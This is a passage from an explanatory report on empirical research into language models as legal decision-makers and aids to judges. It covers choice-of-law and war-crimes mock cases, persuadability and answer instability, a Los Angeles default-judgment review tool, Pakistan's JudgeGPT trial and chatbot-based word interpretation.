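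In one version of the case, the court is in Wyoming, the accident happened in Kansas and Parker is the sympathetic party. A judge who follows the rule must apply Kansas law and cut her award by $500,000. Only one of the three judges who received this version did so.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) sent the same documents to OpenAI's GPT-5, told it to act as a federal district judge, and asked it to name a state and explain its choice in a paragraph. They ran each version 25 times. GPT-5 chose the correct state in all 200 runs, compared with 32 of the 61 judges (52 percent). Sympathy had no detectable effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

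| Where the court sits | Correct law | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 runs that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The judges chose Nebraska law about as often when it was wrong (19 of 28) as when it was right (23 of 33). Posner and Saran suspect many of them thought it unjust to cut a disfigured woman's award by two-thirds. The sample is too small to prove this, but the two Wyoming judges who wrongly avoided the cap both relied on a public policy exception.

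Simple mistakes also explain part of the pattern. In South Dakota, 26 judges chose the wrong state, and 14 of them misread the test by looking at where the parties lived after the accident instead of where they lived when it happened. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong answers.

Posner and Saran also doubt that every departure in South Dakota was an error. The state's test lists several connections to weigh, and the sources in the file even let a court consider which state has the better law. Counting only decisions under Wyoming's firm rule raises the judges' score to 10 out of 13 and narrows the gap, though the sample is tiny.

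The same case produced very different results in other models.

| Decision-maker | Followed the law | Pattern in the errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | More errors under South Dakota's looser test |
| GPT-4o | 90% | All in South Dakota, all avoiding the cap |
| o4-mini | 79% | Depended on where the accident happened |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | More errors in South Dakota, and a tendency to avoid the cap |
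| Federal judges | 52% | A tendency to avoid the cap |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | A tendency to avoid the cap |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | Right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming |

GPT-4.1 apparently applied the law of the parties' home state regardless of the local rule. Running it again would not have exposed the problem, because it made the same error each time. GPT-5's perfect scores come from 200 runs of one dispute, so they are weak evidence of how it would handle other areas of law. It does not seem to have got them by remembering the original study. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 where the materials came from, it could not identify the source and more than once named the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had nothing to do with them.

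### A war-crimes appeal

The other case is harder, and the human judges' results are more troubling. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), federal judges spent 55 minutes on a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military leader had supplied forces that committed atrocities, and the question was whether aiding a crime requires help "specifically directed" at it. Some judges received a tribunal precedent that did not require specific direction, which supported the conviction. Others received one that did, which favoured reversal. The defendant was described as either a Croat who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal.

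The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while the two defendants' convictions were upheld at rates that differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendants' characters. Spamann and Klöhn then gave the case to 91 students at elite American law schools, who responded to the precedent and not to the defendant (*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, 2024). The judges' indifference to precedent probably extends beyond this small American sample. Spamann and colleagues tested 299 judges in seven countries on an appeal of the same kind and could barely detect an effect of precedent (*Judges in the Lab*, 2021).

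Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, ran the case through GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination of precedent and defendant. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so it worked from summaries it had written itself. They published the gaps between the groups, which imply that each upheld the conviction at these rates:

| Precedent | Defendant | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
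| Supports conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Supports conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Favours reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Favours reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |

The judges' 40 percent is the most striking figure, but only 31 judges took part, so each of their percentages reflects fewer than ten people on average. Like the students, GPT-4o responded to precedent and not to sympathy, but it still upheld the conviction about three times in four when the precedent supported reversal. Posner and Saran think it may lean towards upholding because most real appeals fail. The summaries may also have removed much of what made the defendants likeable or unlikeable.

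Newer models can read the whole file. Gemini 3 Pro's decisions differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points on average and from the students' by 33. A model that upheld every conviction the precedent supported and no others would produce almost exactly those gaps, so Gemini probably followed precedent much more strictly than the students did. Llama 4 Scout responded to sympathy, as did GPT-4.1 at one setting, but most of the models did not.

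Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned the defendant's remorse and dismissed it. In the version of the case where it had always upheld the conviction, it still did so under each of the five judicial philosophies they asked it to adopt. Told to reason as a realist, it gave policy arguments for the result the precedent already required. It responded to the defendant's character only when asked to act as a legal scholar assessing the trial court, and by their account it was then harsher on the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of the judges' tendency.

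### Does this make models better judges?

One interpretation is that language models apply the law more faithfully than judges do. Rules exist partly so that a result does not depend on who hears the case, and a general's later remorse does not change what counts as aiding and abetting. Posner and Saran cite research on bail in New York, where judges could legally consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. A statistical model predicted that risk so much better than the judges that using it could have cut jailing by 41.9 percent with no rise in crime. It was not a language model, however, and most legal questions have no such single measure of success.

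The opposite reading is that the models lack the discretion that judging requires. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, and a judge who bends a rule to avoid a cruel result may keep the public's trust in the law. For example, some of the judges who decided Parker's case in 2017 and 2018 refused to apply the damages cap, while GPT-5 enforced it every time it applied. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's real cap as unconstitutional, so the judges who refused had reached the result that Kansas soon adopted.

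Posner and Saran lean towards the second reading in *Judge AI*, mainly because GPT-4o decided like the students, and few people would say students make better judges than professionals. They would let AI decide some low-stakes disputes governed by mechanical rules, subject to review by human judges. In *Silicon Formalism* they are less sure and end by asking whether models are becoming better or worse than human judges.

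The comparison with students is weaker than it looks, because students could be better than judges at ignoring an irrelevant detail in a one-hour exercise on paper, even though they would surely be worse at running a trial or weighing a witness's word. The judges' response to sympathy is also hard to defend as discretion, because none of them admitted to it. A losing party cannot answer a reason that the judge leaves out, and an appeal court cannot review it. The Wyoming judges who openly invoked public policy are easier to defend, since a higher court could have reviewed their reasoning and rejected it.

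### When one side argues better

The mock cases gave both sides competent briefs, but real litigants often have unequal lawyers, or none. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how much a better advocate can sway a model. They used fifteen real appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty model set-ups acted as judges, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

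The software assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a model that decided purely on the case should let each advocate win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from that for each pair of advocates:

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of contests between them. If one of them wins 75 percent of the time, the score is 0.25. The highest possible score is 0.5.

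Every model acting as judge was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58 to 70 percent of contests, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, the stronger one won between 63 and more than 90 percent. When the judge was a large commercial model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that range was about 66 to 79 percent.

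A judge ought to respond to a better argument, so some of this is desirable. Suttle and Lillis found that the legal content of the arguments played some part. An advocate model that had seen the points lawyers made in the real case beat the same model without them in all eight match-ups, though mostly by small margins. They also asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments, and the two agreed on only 100. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest. The models rated GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did, so the models may be responding to qualities that lawyers don't value.

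The study does not compare models with human judges. Good lawyers sway human judges too, and nobody has measured whether that effect is larger or smaller than the one found in models. If models are easier to sway, people without lawyers would probably be hurt most, unless their own chatbots write equally persuasive briefs.

A model can be hard to persuade without judging independently. GPT-5-nano, a small model, was the least persuadable of all with its reasoning at the minimum setting. But 58 percent of its decisions changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides, which has no legal significance, so it was apparently deciding almost at random. The same swap changed between 11 and 18 percent of the large commercial models' decisions.

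Another test resembles how people use chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning allowance, first decided each case without arguments. It reached the opposite result 11 percent of the time when a new request included an argument only for the other side, and 55 percent of the time when that argument came as a reply to its first answer. GPT-5.1 switched after only 6 to 11 percent of such replies. A judge who argues with a chatbot until it agrees may therefore learn very little about the law.

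### The same question, a different answer

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) compared language models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who lost his post after he settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. They condensed 500 federal appeals in which a judge had dissented into short summaries, with new names and the best arguments for each side. They then asked each of three models 20 times who should win each case, using the same wording every time and setting the models' randomness control to zero.

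Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model whose randomness could not be turned off, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it was given. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. The first three models agreed with the real court between 46 and 54 percent of the time, close to chance, but with each other at least 70 percent of the time.

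Current models are steadier than those older ones, but they still vary. When Suttle and Lillis gave the large commercial models the facts and the legal issue without any arguments, the models returned their most common answer between 89 and 97 percent of the time. These figures are percentages of answers, whereas the older ones are percentages of questions with any disagreement, so comparing them doesn't show how much models have improved.

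Most newer research on stability concerns models that grade other texts, which computer scientists also call judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 16 of them and found that average agreement between repeated runs fell from 0.943 on an easier set of tasks to 0.911 on a harder one, though Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at about 0.98 on both. *JudgeSense* (2026), which covers 25 models, found that rewording a request lowered agreement on all four tasks, even after allowing for how often each model disagreed with itself on identical wording. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) adds that a model can become more consistent across repeated runs while becoming more sensitive to wording. Asking a chatbot the identical question again may therefore not reveal that its answer depends on the wording.

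The legal experiments suggest that models decide a case less consistently when it is more evenly balanced. GPT-5 gave the same answer in every run of each version of Parker's case, even when Posner and Saran told it in its instructions that it was taking part in an experiment. GPT-4o was much less consistent in the war-crimes appeal, where two real rulings of the tribunal conflicted. A later rerun with the same settings produced a different outcome in 24 of 100 runs.

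Judges also disagree in close cases, which is why Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could find 500 split decisions. But a split panel publishes its disagreement, while a clerk who asks a model once sees a single fluent answer, with no sign that the next run might favour the other party. A clerk who asks several times can keep the answer that suits the draft. Judges who ask a chatbot what a word means have the same problem.

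### What the mock cases leave out

In all of these tests, someone else had already settled the facts. The war-crimes file contained a statement of agreed facts, and Parker's judges started from a colleague's findings. In Phyllis Anderson's lawsuit, the central task was deciding whom to believe. The fact that a model chose the right state's law 200 times doesn't show whether it can judge credibility, which is the part of a ruling that appeal courts are least willing to re-examine.

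The files also contained every source GPT-5 needed, all of them real. It did not have to search for precedents, which is the step at which lawyers' chatbots most often invent cases. Nor did it have to notice an argument that neither side had raised.

The human judges also worked under artificial conditions. They had less than an hour and no clerks or colleagues to consult, and Posner and Saran warn that the judges' performance may not reflect how they decide real cases. With more time, some of the 14 South Dakota judges who looked at the wrong date would probably have noticed the mistake.

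Nobody went to prison or lost money in these experiments either. Real consequences might make judges more careful about the law, or more reluctant to impose a result that seems unjust, and the experiments cannot show which. Unlike a model, a judge also signs the ruling, may have to explain a damages cap to the injured person in open court, and can have the case reassigned to another judge, as happened to Henry Wingate. Courts that use models mostly keep a judge in charge, so how well people decide with a model's help matters more in practice than how a model decides alone.

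## Do people decide better with a model's help?

The fullest answer so far comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, a ruling without a trial. Only 6 percent of defendants in debt cases at the county's Superior Court respond, so usually no opponent points out flaws in the plaintiff's papers. Each year the court sends as many as 30,000 of these requests to its own lawyers, who spend about four minutes on each and must check more than a dozen legal requirements.

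### Errors in judgments the court had granted

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid accounts from lenders and sue the borrowers. Three law students independently checked each file, using guidelines the researchers had written with the court's judges and lawyers. The researchers treated the majority view as correct. Each check took about 14 minutes.

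The court should have refused 4 percent of the judgments outright, for example because the company had sued after the four-year deadline or had not proved that it owned the debt. In 10 percent, the company had asked for more than its complaint allowed, and the court should have awarded less. In 32 percent, the court should have required the company to amend its papers first, for example to supply proof of the debtor's last known address.

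If the 4 percent figure held for all 30,000 requests, the court would be granting about 1,200 judgments a year that it should refuse. The sample contains only seven or eight such cases, so the true share could be between about 2 and 8 percent. The court's own checks seem to have caught very little. Of 92 randomly chosen requests, six had defects serious enough to bar judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on those grounds.

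### How the tool checks a file

The researchers then built a Default Assistant, which tests each file against seven requirements. It runs on GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model that got every Wyoming version of Parker's car accident case wrong, but the questions here are much narrower. The software turns the scanned pages into text and retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant to each question. The model copies out the passages that bear on the question. Ordinary software then looks for each passage in the original file, discards any it cannot find, and replaces the rest with the file's exact wording. After this check, the model recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation linked to the quotations. If the question is when the debtor last paid, the reviewer sees a date, the sentence in the complaint that gives it, and a link to the page.

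Working in this order keeps out false quotations like the 16 in the *Fletcher* brief, but the model can still misread a genuine passage.

Quotations also make wrong advice easier to catch. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which free-form explanations made people more likely to follow a model's mistakes. A fluent explanation gives the reader reasons to agree, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A reader can check a quotation against the record, which takes much less time than searching a file that averages 55 pages. The same contrast appeared in another experiment they cite, in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting passages cut the students' working time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, whereas AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

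Quotations help less when the problem is that something is missing from the file. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that a document contains a date, but she has to read the whole file to confirm that no document proves who owned the debt.

### What the trial found

To test the tool, the researchers recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes in a session designed with one of the court's lawyers. The students spent up to ten minutes on each file. All of them used the same checklist, and a randomly chosen group also saw the tool's recommendations and quotations. The table shows how often their answers were correct.

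| What the file must show | Students alone | Students with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the debtor last paid, and that the company sued in time | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| The balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| The debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Every owner of the debt since then | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| A contract or statement showing that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
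| A sworn declaration from someone who knows the records | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| A request no larger than the complaint allows | 90% | 91% | 93% |

On the average requirement, students with the tool were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster. Accuracy rose from about 88 to 94 percent, eliminating nearly half of the errors, and the time per requirement fell from about 49 seconds to 37. The gains were largest where the student had to search many pages for one fact. The comparison rests on 408 reviews, 204 in each group, which is about half of the 792 that 66 students doing 12 cases each would produce. Worledge and colleagues do not explain the difference.

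Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students wrongly found a fatal defect in about 35 of 193 valid requests without the tool and in about 17 with it. Of the eleven requests that did have a fatal defect, they caught eight without the tool and nine with it. The only problem the tool clearly helped students catch was a company asking for too much money. They spotted 11 of 18 such requests without the tool and 17 with it.

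The court has the opposite problem, because it refuses almost nothing. Students without the tool caught most of the fatal defects, while the court had caught none of the six in its sample, so a checklist and six more minutes may help more than the software. The two could also be combined, since a court that doesn't have ten minutes for each file may still have time for a checklist if a tool finds the relevant lines.

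### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Worledge and colleagues count over-reliance when a student accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that an unaided student got right. They found a few such cases for most requirements, but students still caught most of the tool's mistakes. They chart the counts for each requirement without giving an overall rate, but their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. A student with the tool could go wrong in only two ways:

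errors with the tool = wrong advice followed + right advice rejected.

The tool made 1,428 recommendations, one for each of seven requirements in 204 reviews, and roughly 100 were wrong. The students using it made roughly 90 errors. They caught most of the tool's mistakes, so fewer than about 50 of their errors came from following wrong advice, and at least 40 came from rejecting right advice. They therefore rejected between about 3 and 7 percent of the tool's right recommendations.

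Both kinds of error limited what the students added. Their average accuracy with the tool was only about one point higher than the tool's own, a difference that could be due to chance, and on the amount requested they did slightly worse than the tool alone. A reviewer is still needed, since someone has to answer for a judgment. But the students in this trial introduced nearly as many errors as they removed, which matters to any court that relies on staff to catch a tool's mistakes.

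### How far the result extends

The students were new to the work, whereas court staff often have months of experience and feedback from judges. Experienced reviewers might spot bad advice more easily or need the tool less. The students also had ten minutes instead of four. Reviewers with less time could benefit more from the tool, or they could start accepting its recommendations without opening the quotations.

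The task was also unusually suited to software, because the seven tests are fixed, each has a yes-or-no answer, and all the evidence is on paper. When a judge has to decide whether a witness is lying, there is no passage for a tool to highlight. The researchers built the tool they were testing, and they warn that encoding the rules in software makes them harder to change. This matters in Los Angeles, where several judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay, or second-hand evidence. Reassuringly, the tool's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point when the researchers replaced defendants' names with ones that suggest a different race or sex.

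Other trials cover less formulaic work. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), GPT-4 made law students much faster at realistic legal tasks but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. Later tools improved quality more. In an experiment with OpenAI's o1-preview and the legal research tool Vincent, AI improved students' work on four of six tasks (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports a trial with about 100 students in which AI improved summaries of legal sources by 50 to 70 percent.

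Graders in these trials scored qualities such as analysis, organisation and clarity. Those scores are weak evidence of whether a judge would reach the right result, because a well-organised memo can support the wrong party.

### What judges do with risk scores

Researchers have studied advice to real judges for longer in criminal cases. Many American courts give judges a score estimating the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. Most of these scores come from simple statistical formulas, not language models. One widely used score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on these scores and concluded that they have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

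The strongest study is a randomised field trial of that score with 1,891 cases. Decisions matched the score's recommendations 70 percent of the time, but errors in predicting reoffending were about as common with the score as without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write of "judges" in this trial, but Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe a single judge. If there was only one, the score's lack of effect on errors may largely reflect that judge's habits.

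Judges overrode the scores often, and the review found little sign of over-reliance. In Virginia, the scores affected sentences less over time. But overriding a score does not always improve the decision. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they weighed aggravating circumstances that the algorithm left out. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, which predict misconduct poorly. When the Virginia judges departed from the advice, they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

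Written advice could affect judges quite differently from a risk score. A score answers one narrow question and doesn't change the rest of the file, so a judge can note it and move on. A summary determines which facts she reads first, and perhaps which ones she reads at all. A judge can also reject a score without extra work, but if she rejects a finished draft, she has to write another. On the other hand, prose with quotations lets her examine the reasons and find the weak step, which a score doesn't. The research on risk scores therefore can't show whether judges would resist a chatbot's draft as readily.

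### Trials with sitting judges

The largest experiment with judges took place in Pakistan's trial courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. They randomly split 1,559 judges who had volunteered for a training programme into three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, got the chatbot and six evening classes on using it, including how to check its citations. The second, of 180, got the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and the third, of 182, got only the general course.

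Training greatly increased use. Judges who took the specific classes sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who had the chatbot but took only the general course. They used it more for improving text and summarising, and less for open legal questions, a use the classes had warned against. The classes treated summarising as low-risk, but the restraining order in Mississippi went wrong after a clerk used Perplexity to pull together information from the docket.

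The researchers also found that districts with more of these trained judges closed more cases. Districts where about a fifth of the judges had the chatbot and the specific classes closed about 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3 percent. Taken at face value, this would mean each trained judge closed nearly a third more cases, which seems like a lot for a tool they used about five times a week. A district's share of trained judges also depends on how many volunteered there, and the records cover only one year after the training began. The trial is much stronger evidence that training changes how judges use a chatbot than that it speeds up courts by that much.

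It is harder to tell whether the rulings were better. Appeals per thousand closed cases fell by less than 1 percent, but an appeal shows only that the loser objected, and higher courts may take years to decide which rulings to reverse. When a language model compared each judge's earlier and later opinions, it rated the later one higher in about 59 percent of pairs for trained judges and 42 percent for the group without the chatbot. Its choices matched those of two Pakistani lawyers about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. But it compared only the writing and reasoning, without the case files, and a model may give higher ratings to prose that another model helped to write.

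The chat logs show how much judges delegate. They asked for information in nearly 60 percent of prompts. In about a fifth, they asked the chatbot to write or edit something after they had apparently settled the result. In another fifth, they asked it to assess the right decision, produce the reasoning or write an order, with little input of their own. Mehmood and colleagues did not test whether these answers changed the outcomes judges reached.

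Smaller court pilots have measured use and satisfaction instead. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) covers 22 volunteer judges who used AI agents between December 2025 and March 2026. According to the court's summary of the results, *AI Pilot Project* (2026), the evidence consists of surveys, usage records and the agents' answers to 90 invented questions. In Britain, the government's Justice AI Unit reports that a transcription tool let immigration judges take fewer notes and prepare decisions faster. Neither pilot shows whether the rulings were right. The Nuffield Foundation concludes that courts are adopting AI faster than independent researchers can study its effects on the people who use them.

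### Does a draft pull the judge towards its result?

Anchoring is an effect in which a first number or suggestion pulls a later judgment towards it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments that found it in judges and other legal professionals, including one in which they gave longer sentences after rolling a higher number on dice. A reasoned draft from a model might well influence them more than a meaningless number does.

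The timing of a model's advice also seems to matter. In two experiments, participants judged mock defendants with advice they believed came from an AI system. Wrong advice made them less accurate, particularly when they saw it before forming their own view. This supports the early adopters' practice of deciding first and drafting afterwards, though the participants were not judges and the advice was not a draft ruling.

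No published experiment seems to have measured how far a language model's draft anchors a judge. Liu and Li's experiment in China came closest, but it concerned whether a model entrenches a judge's own mistake. The mock cases that Spamann and his colleagues gave to judges would suit such a test. Researchers could give every judge the same file, randomly attach a draft for one side, a draft for the other, or no draft, and compare the rulings.

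Such a test would show only how judges react at first. Wang and Baiocchi split the effect of advice into two parts:

total effect = effect on first use + effect of habit.

A tool that helps on the first day could do harm after a year if people stop checking it, or help more once they learn where it fails. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, and only 51 took account of such changes. The Los Angeles students used the tool in a single four-hour session, so their results are close to the effect on first use. They were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with it, so the tool would be harmful overall only if habit reduced accuracy by more than that.

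Wang and Baiocchi also define a "skilling effect", which is how people perform when the tool is taken away. The only evidence from legal work is encouraging. In the Minnesota trial, students who had used AI early on did better at later tasks without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* The Los Angeles researchers are planning a year-long study with the Superior Court, which should show whether staff keep opening the quotations after the tool has been right for months.

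## Can a model tell a court what words mean?

The Los Angeles tool checks whether a file contains a date or an amount. Many disputes depend on the meaning of a word that a statute or contract leaves undefined. If a park bans vehicles, for example, someone has to decide whether the ban applies to an ambulance. American judges usually start from the word's ordinary meaning, and since 2024 a few of them have asked chatbots what that meaning is.

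### How judges look up a word

Most judges begin with their own understanding of the words, test it on imagined examples and then open a dictionary. Dictionaries list several meanings without showing which one fits the case, so the judge has to choose, and opinions seldom explain the choice. Critics call it dictionary shopping when a judge picks a definition because it supports the result the judge already prefers.

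Two other methods try to measure usage directly. In corpus linguistics, a researcher searches a large collection of real texts and counts how people use the word. Critics object that whoever compiles the collection has too much say over what goes into it. The other method is to survey ordinary speakers. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested during a Supreme Court argument that polling 100 of them might be the best way to settle such questions (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025, *Prompting from the bench*), but courts rarely have the time or money for a survey.

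Judges also want the meaning a word had when the text was adopted. A judge interpreting Title VII, the law Phyllis Anderson sued under, looks for what its words meant in 1964.

### Is a trampoline "landscaping"?

James Snell, a contractor, installed a ground-level trampoline in a yard, with a retaining wall around the pit and a decorative wooden cap. When a lawsuit alleged that a child had been hurt on the cap, he asked his insurer to defend him. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the word. The trial judge compared dictionary definitions and decided that the work was not landscaping.

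In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled for the insurer without having to define "landscaping". Snell had stated in his application that he did not install playground equipment, and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy.

Judge Kevin Newsom had already spent hours trying to decide whether installing a trampoline counted as landscaping, and he described the attempt in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. One dictionary tied landscaping to plants, which would exclude walkways and garden lights. Another tied it to appearance, but Newsom had once regraded his own yard for purely practical reasons and thought of that as landscaping. When he looked at photographs of the trampoline, he felt that the job was not landscaping, but he could not explain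 why and did not trust the feeling.

He then had a clerk ask ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The answer described altering the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes" and listed paths and fences as examples alongside plants. Newsom thought this sensible and close to his own view. He was wary of accepting it because it matched his view, so he asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT's answer was yes, while the answer from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was that it depends on the definition.

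### The argument for asking

Newsom's main argument is that the models' training data is broad. By the estimate he cites, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 400 to 500 billion words, from novels to comment threads. That is roughly six thousand times the size of the database that Merriam-Webster's editors use to write definitions, which has about 70 million words. Newsom reasons that a system trained to predict the next word in so much everyday writing should capture how people normally use a term. It can also handle context, for example by distinguishing a baseball bat from the animal.

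He also argues that the method is cheap and can be more open than current practice. His queries cost nothing, and he published every question and answer in an appendix, whereas judges who use dictionaries rarely disclose the definitions they rejected. He advises judges to try several phrasings and several models, report all the results, and treat them as one source alongside dictionaries.

Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, two law professors, had made a similar case for contracts in *Generative Interpretation* (2024), which Newsom cites. They argue that a model can be useful without being perfectly accurate, as long as it is harder to misuse than the existing tools. That is a fairly low bar, since a lawyer can already pick the dictionary that suits the client. It also means that the main thing to test is how well the method resists manipulation.

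### Thirty definitions of "physically restrained"

Three months later Newsom tried again in *United States v. Deleon*. Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery without touching him. The federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and two precedents, from 1994 and 2013, held that a robber could do this with a gun, without contact. The Eleventh Circuit (2024) followed them and upheld the sentence. Newsom and Judge Robin Rosenbaum agreed that the court had to follow the precedents, but each wrote that they were wrong.

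Rosenbaum looked up "physically" and "restrained" separately in dictionaries, combined the definitions and concluded that the restraint must act on the body. The official commentary supported her reading, because its examples are victims whom the robber has "tied, bound, or locked up". By her count, at least five other federal appeals courts also require more than pointing a gun and giving an order, while four agree with the Eleventh Circuit's broader reading.

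Newsom thought her method worked here but would fail for phrases such as "white noise", whose meaning nobody could work out from the separate words. No dictionary he knew of defined "physically restrained", so he asked ChatGPT and then Claude. He asked Claude the same question again and was unsettled to get slightly different wording. He then asked GPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, in a new chat each time. All thirty answers described some tangible means of restraint, such as holding a person down or using handcuffs. He decided the small differences were reassuring, because millions of people asked the same question would also word their answers differently while agreeing on a "common core".

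Comparing the models to a crowd is misleading, because thirty answers from three models are not the same as answers from thirty speakers. Repeating a question shows how consistent a model's answers are, but they can be consistently wrong, as GPT-4.1's were in the car accident case.

The definitions also left the dispute open. ChatGPT's first answer referred to physical force "or some kind of device", and a prosecutor could argue that a gun is a device. The judge still has to decide whether a gun restrains someone it never touches. Newsom prefers general questions because he thinks applying a definition to the facts is the judge's job, but in hard cases the disagreement is often about how the definition applies.

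### What a change of wording does

Jonathan Choi, a law professor, tested how stable such answers are in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). According to Purushothama and colleagues, he took the five contract disputes that Arbel and Hoffman had used and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 rewordings of each, compared with about 20 of each in the earlier study. The answers varied considerably for every model and training method he looked at. Some rewordings also changed the substance of the question, so some of the variation may be reasonable.

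Purushothama and colleagues used 138 short disputes based on real insurance policies. In one, a minor accident damages a GPS device inside a car, and the question is whether the device counts as a car "accessory". More than 1,300 Americans had judged these disputes in an earlier study, with about 30 answers for each. The researchers put every dispute to 15 models in nine phrasings, keeping the facts the same. Some phrasings only swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", while others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement about coverage.

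All nine phrasings produced the same result in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. With the plainest phrasing, three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes, which suggests that they were ignoring the facts.

The headline figure exaggerates the problem for better models. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same result in at least seven of the nine phrasings for 125 of the 138 disputes. Four phrasings caused two-thirds of the inconsistent answers, and one of them asked whether the model disagreed that someone was *not* covered, which would confuse many people. But across all the models, the other five phrasings still produced unanimous answers only a third of the time.

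Newsom could reply that these were all questions about particular facts, the kind he advises against. But Brandon Waldon, who also worked on this study, had earlier tested Newsom's own questions with other colleagues. They got contrary answers by making small edits to the "landscaping" and "physically restrained" queries. Because they were trying to get contrary answers, their results show how easily a motivated lawyer could get a favourable answer, but are only weak evidence of how often a neutral judge would get a wrong one.

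In a lawsuit, though, lawyers who want a particular answer write many of the prompts. Each side can try dozens of phrasings and file the most favorable result. Publishing the prompts helps only if the lawyers include the ones they discarded, which is hard to check. Shopping for a favorable dictionary is more limited, because there are only so many respectable dictionaries and the other side can consult the same ones.

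The choice of model also matters. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared how five models applied 56 written rules. Most models tended to read the rules broadly, but this tendency varied with the model and the rule, and the models often disagreed about whether someone had complied. Instructions on how to interpret the rules reduced the disagreement. A broad reading helps the customer when the text is an insurance policy, but means more time in prison when it is a sentencing rule like the one in *Deleon*.

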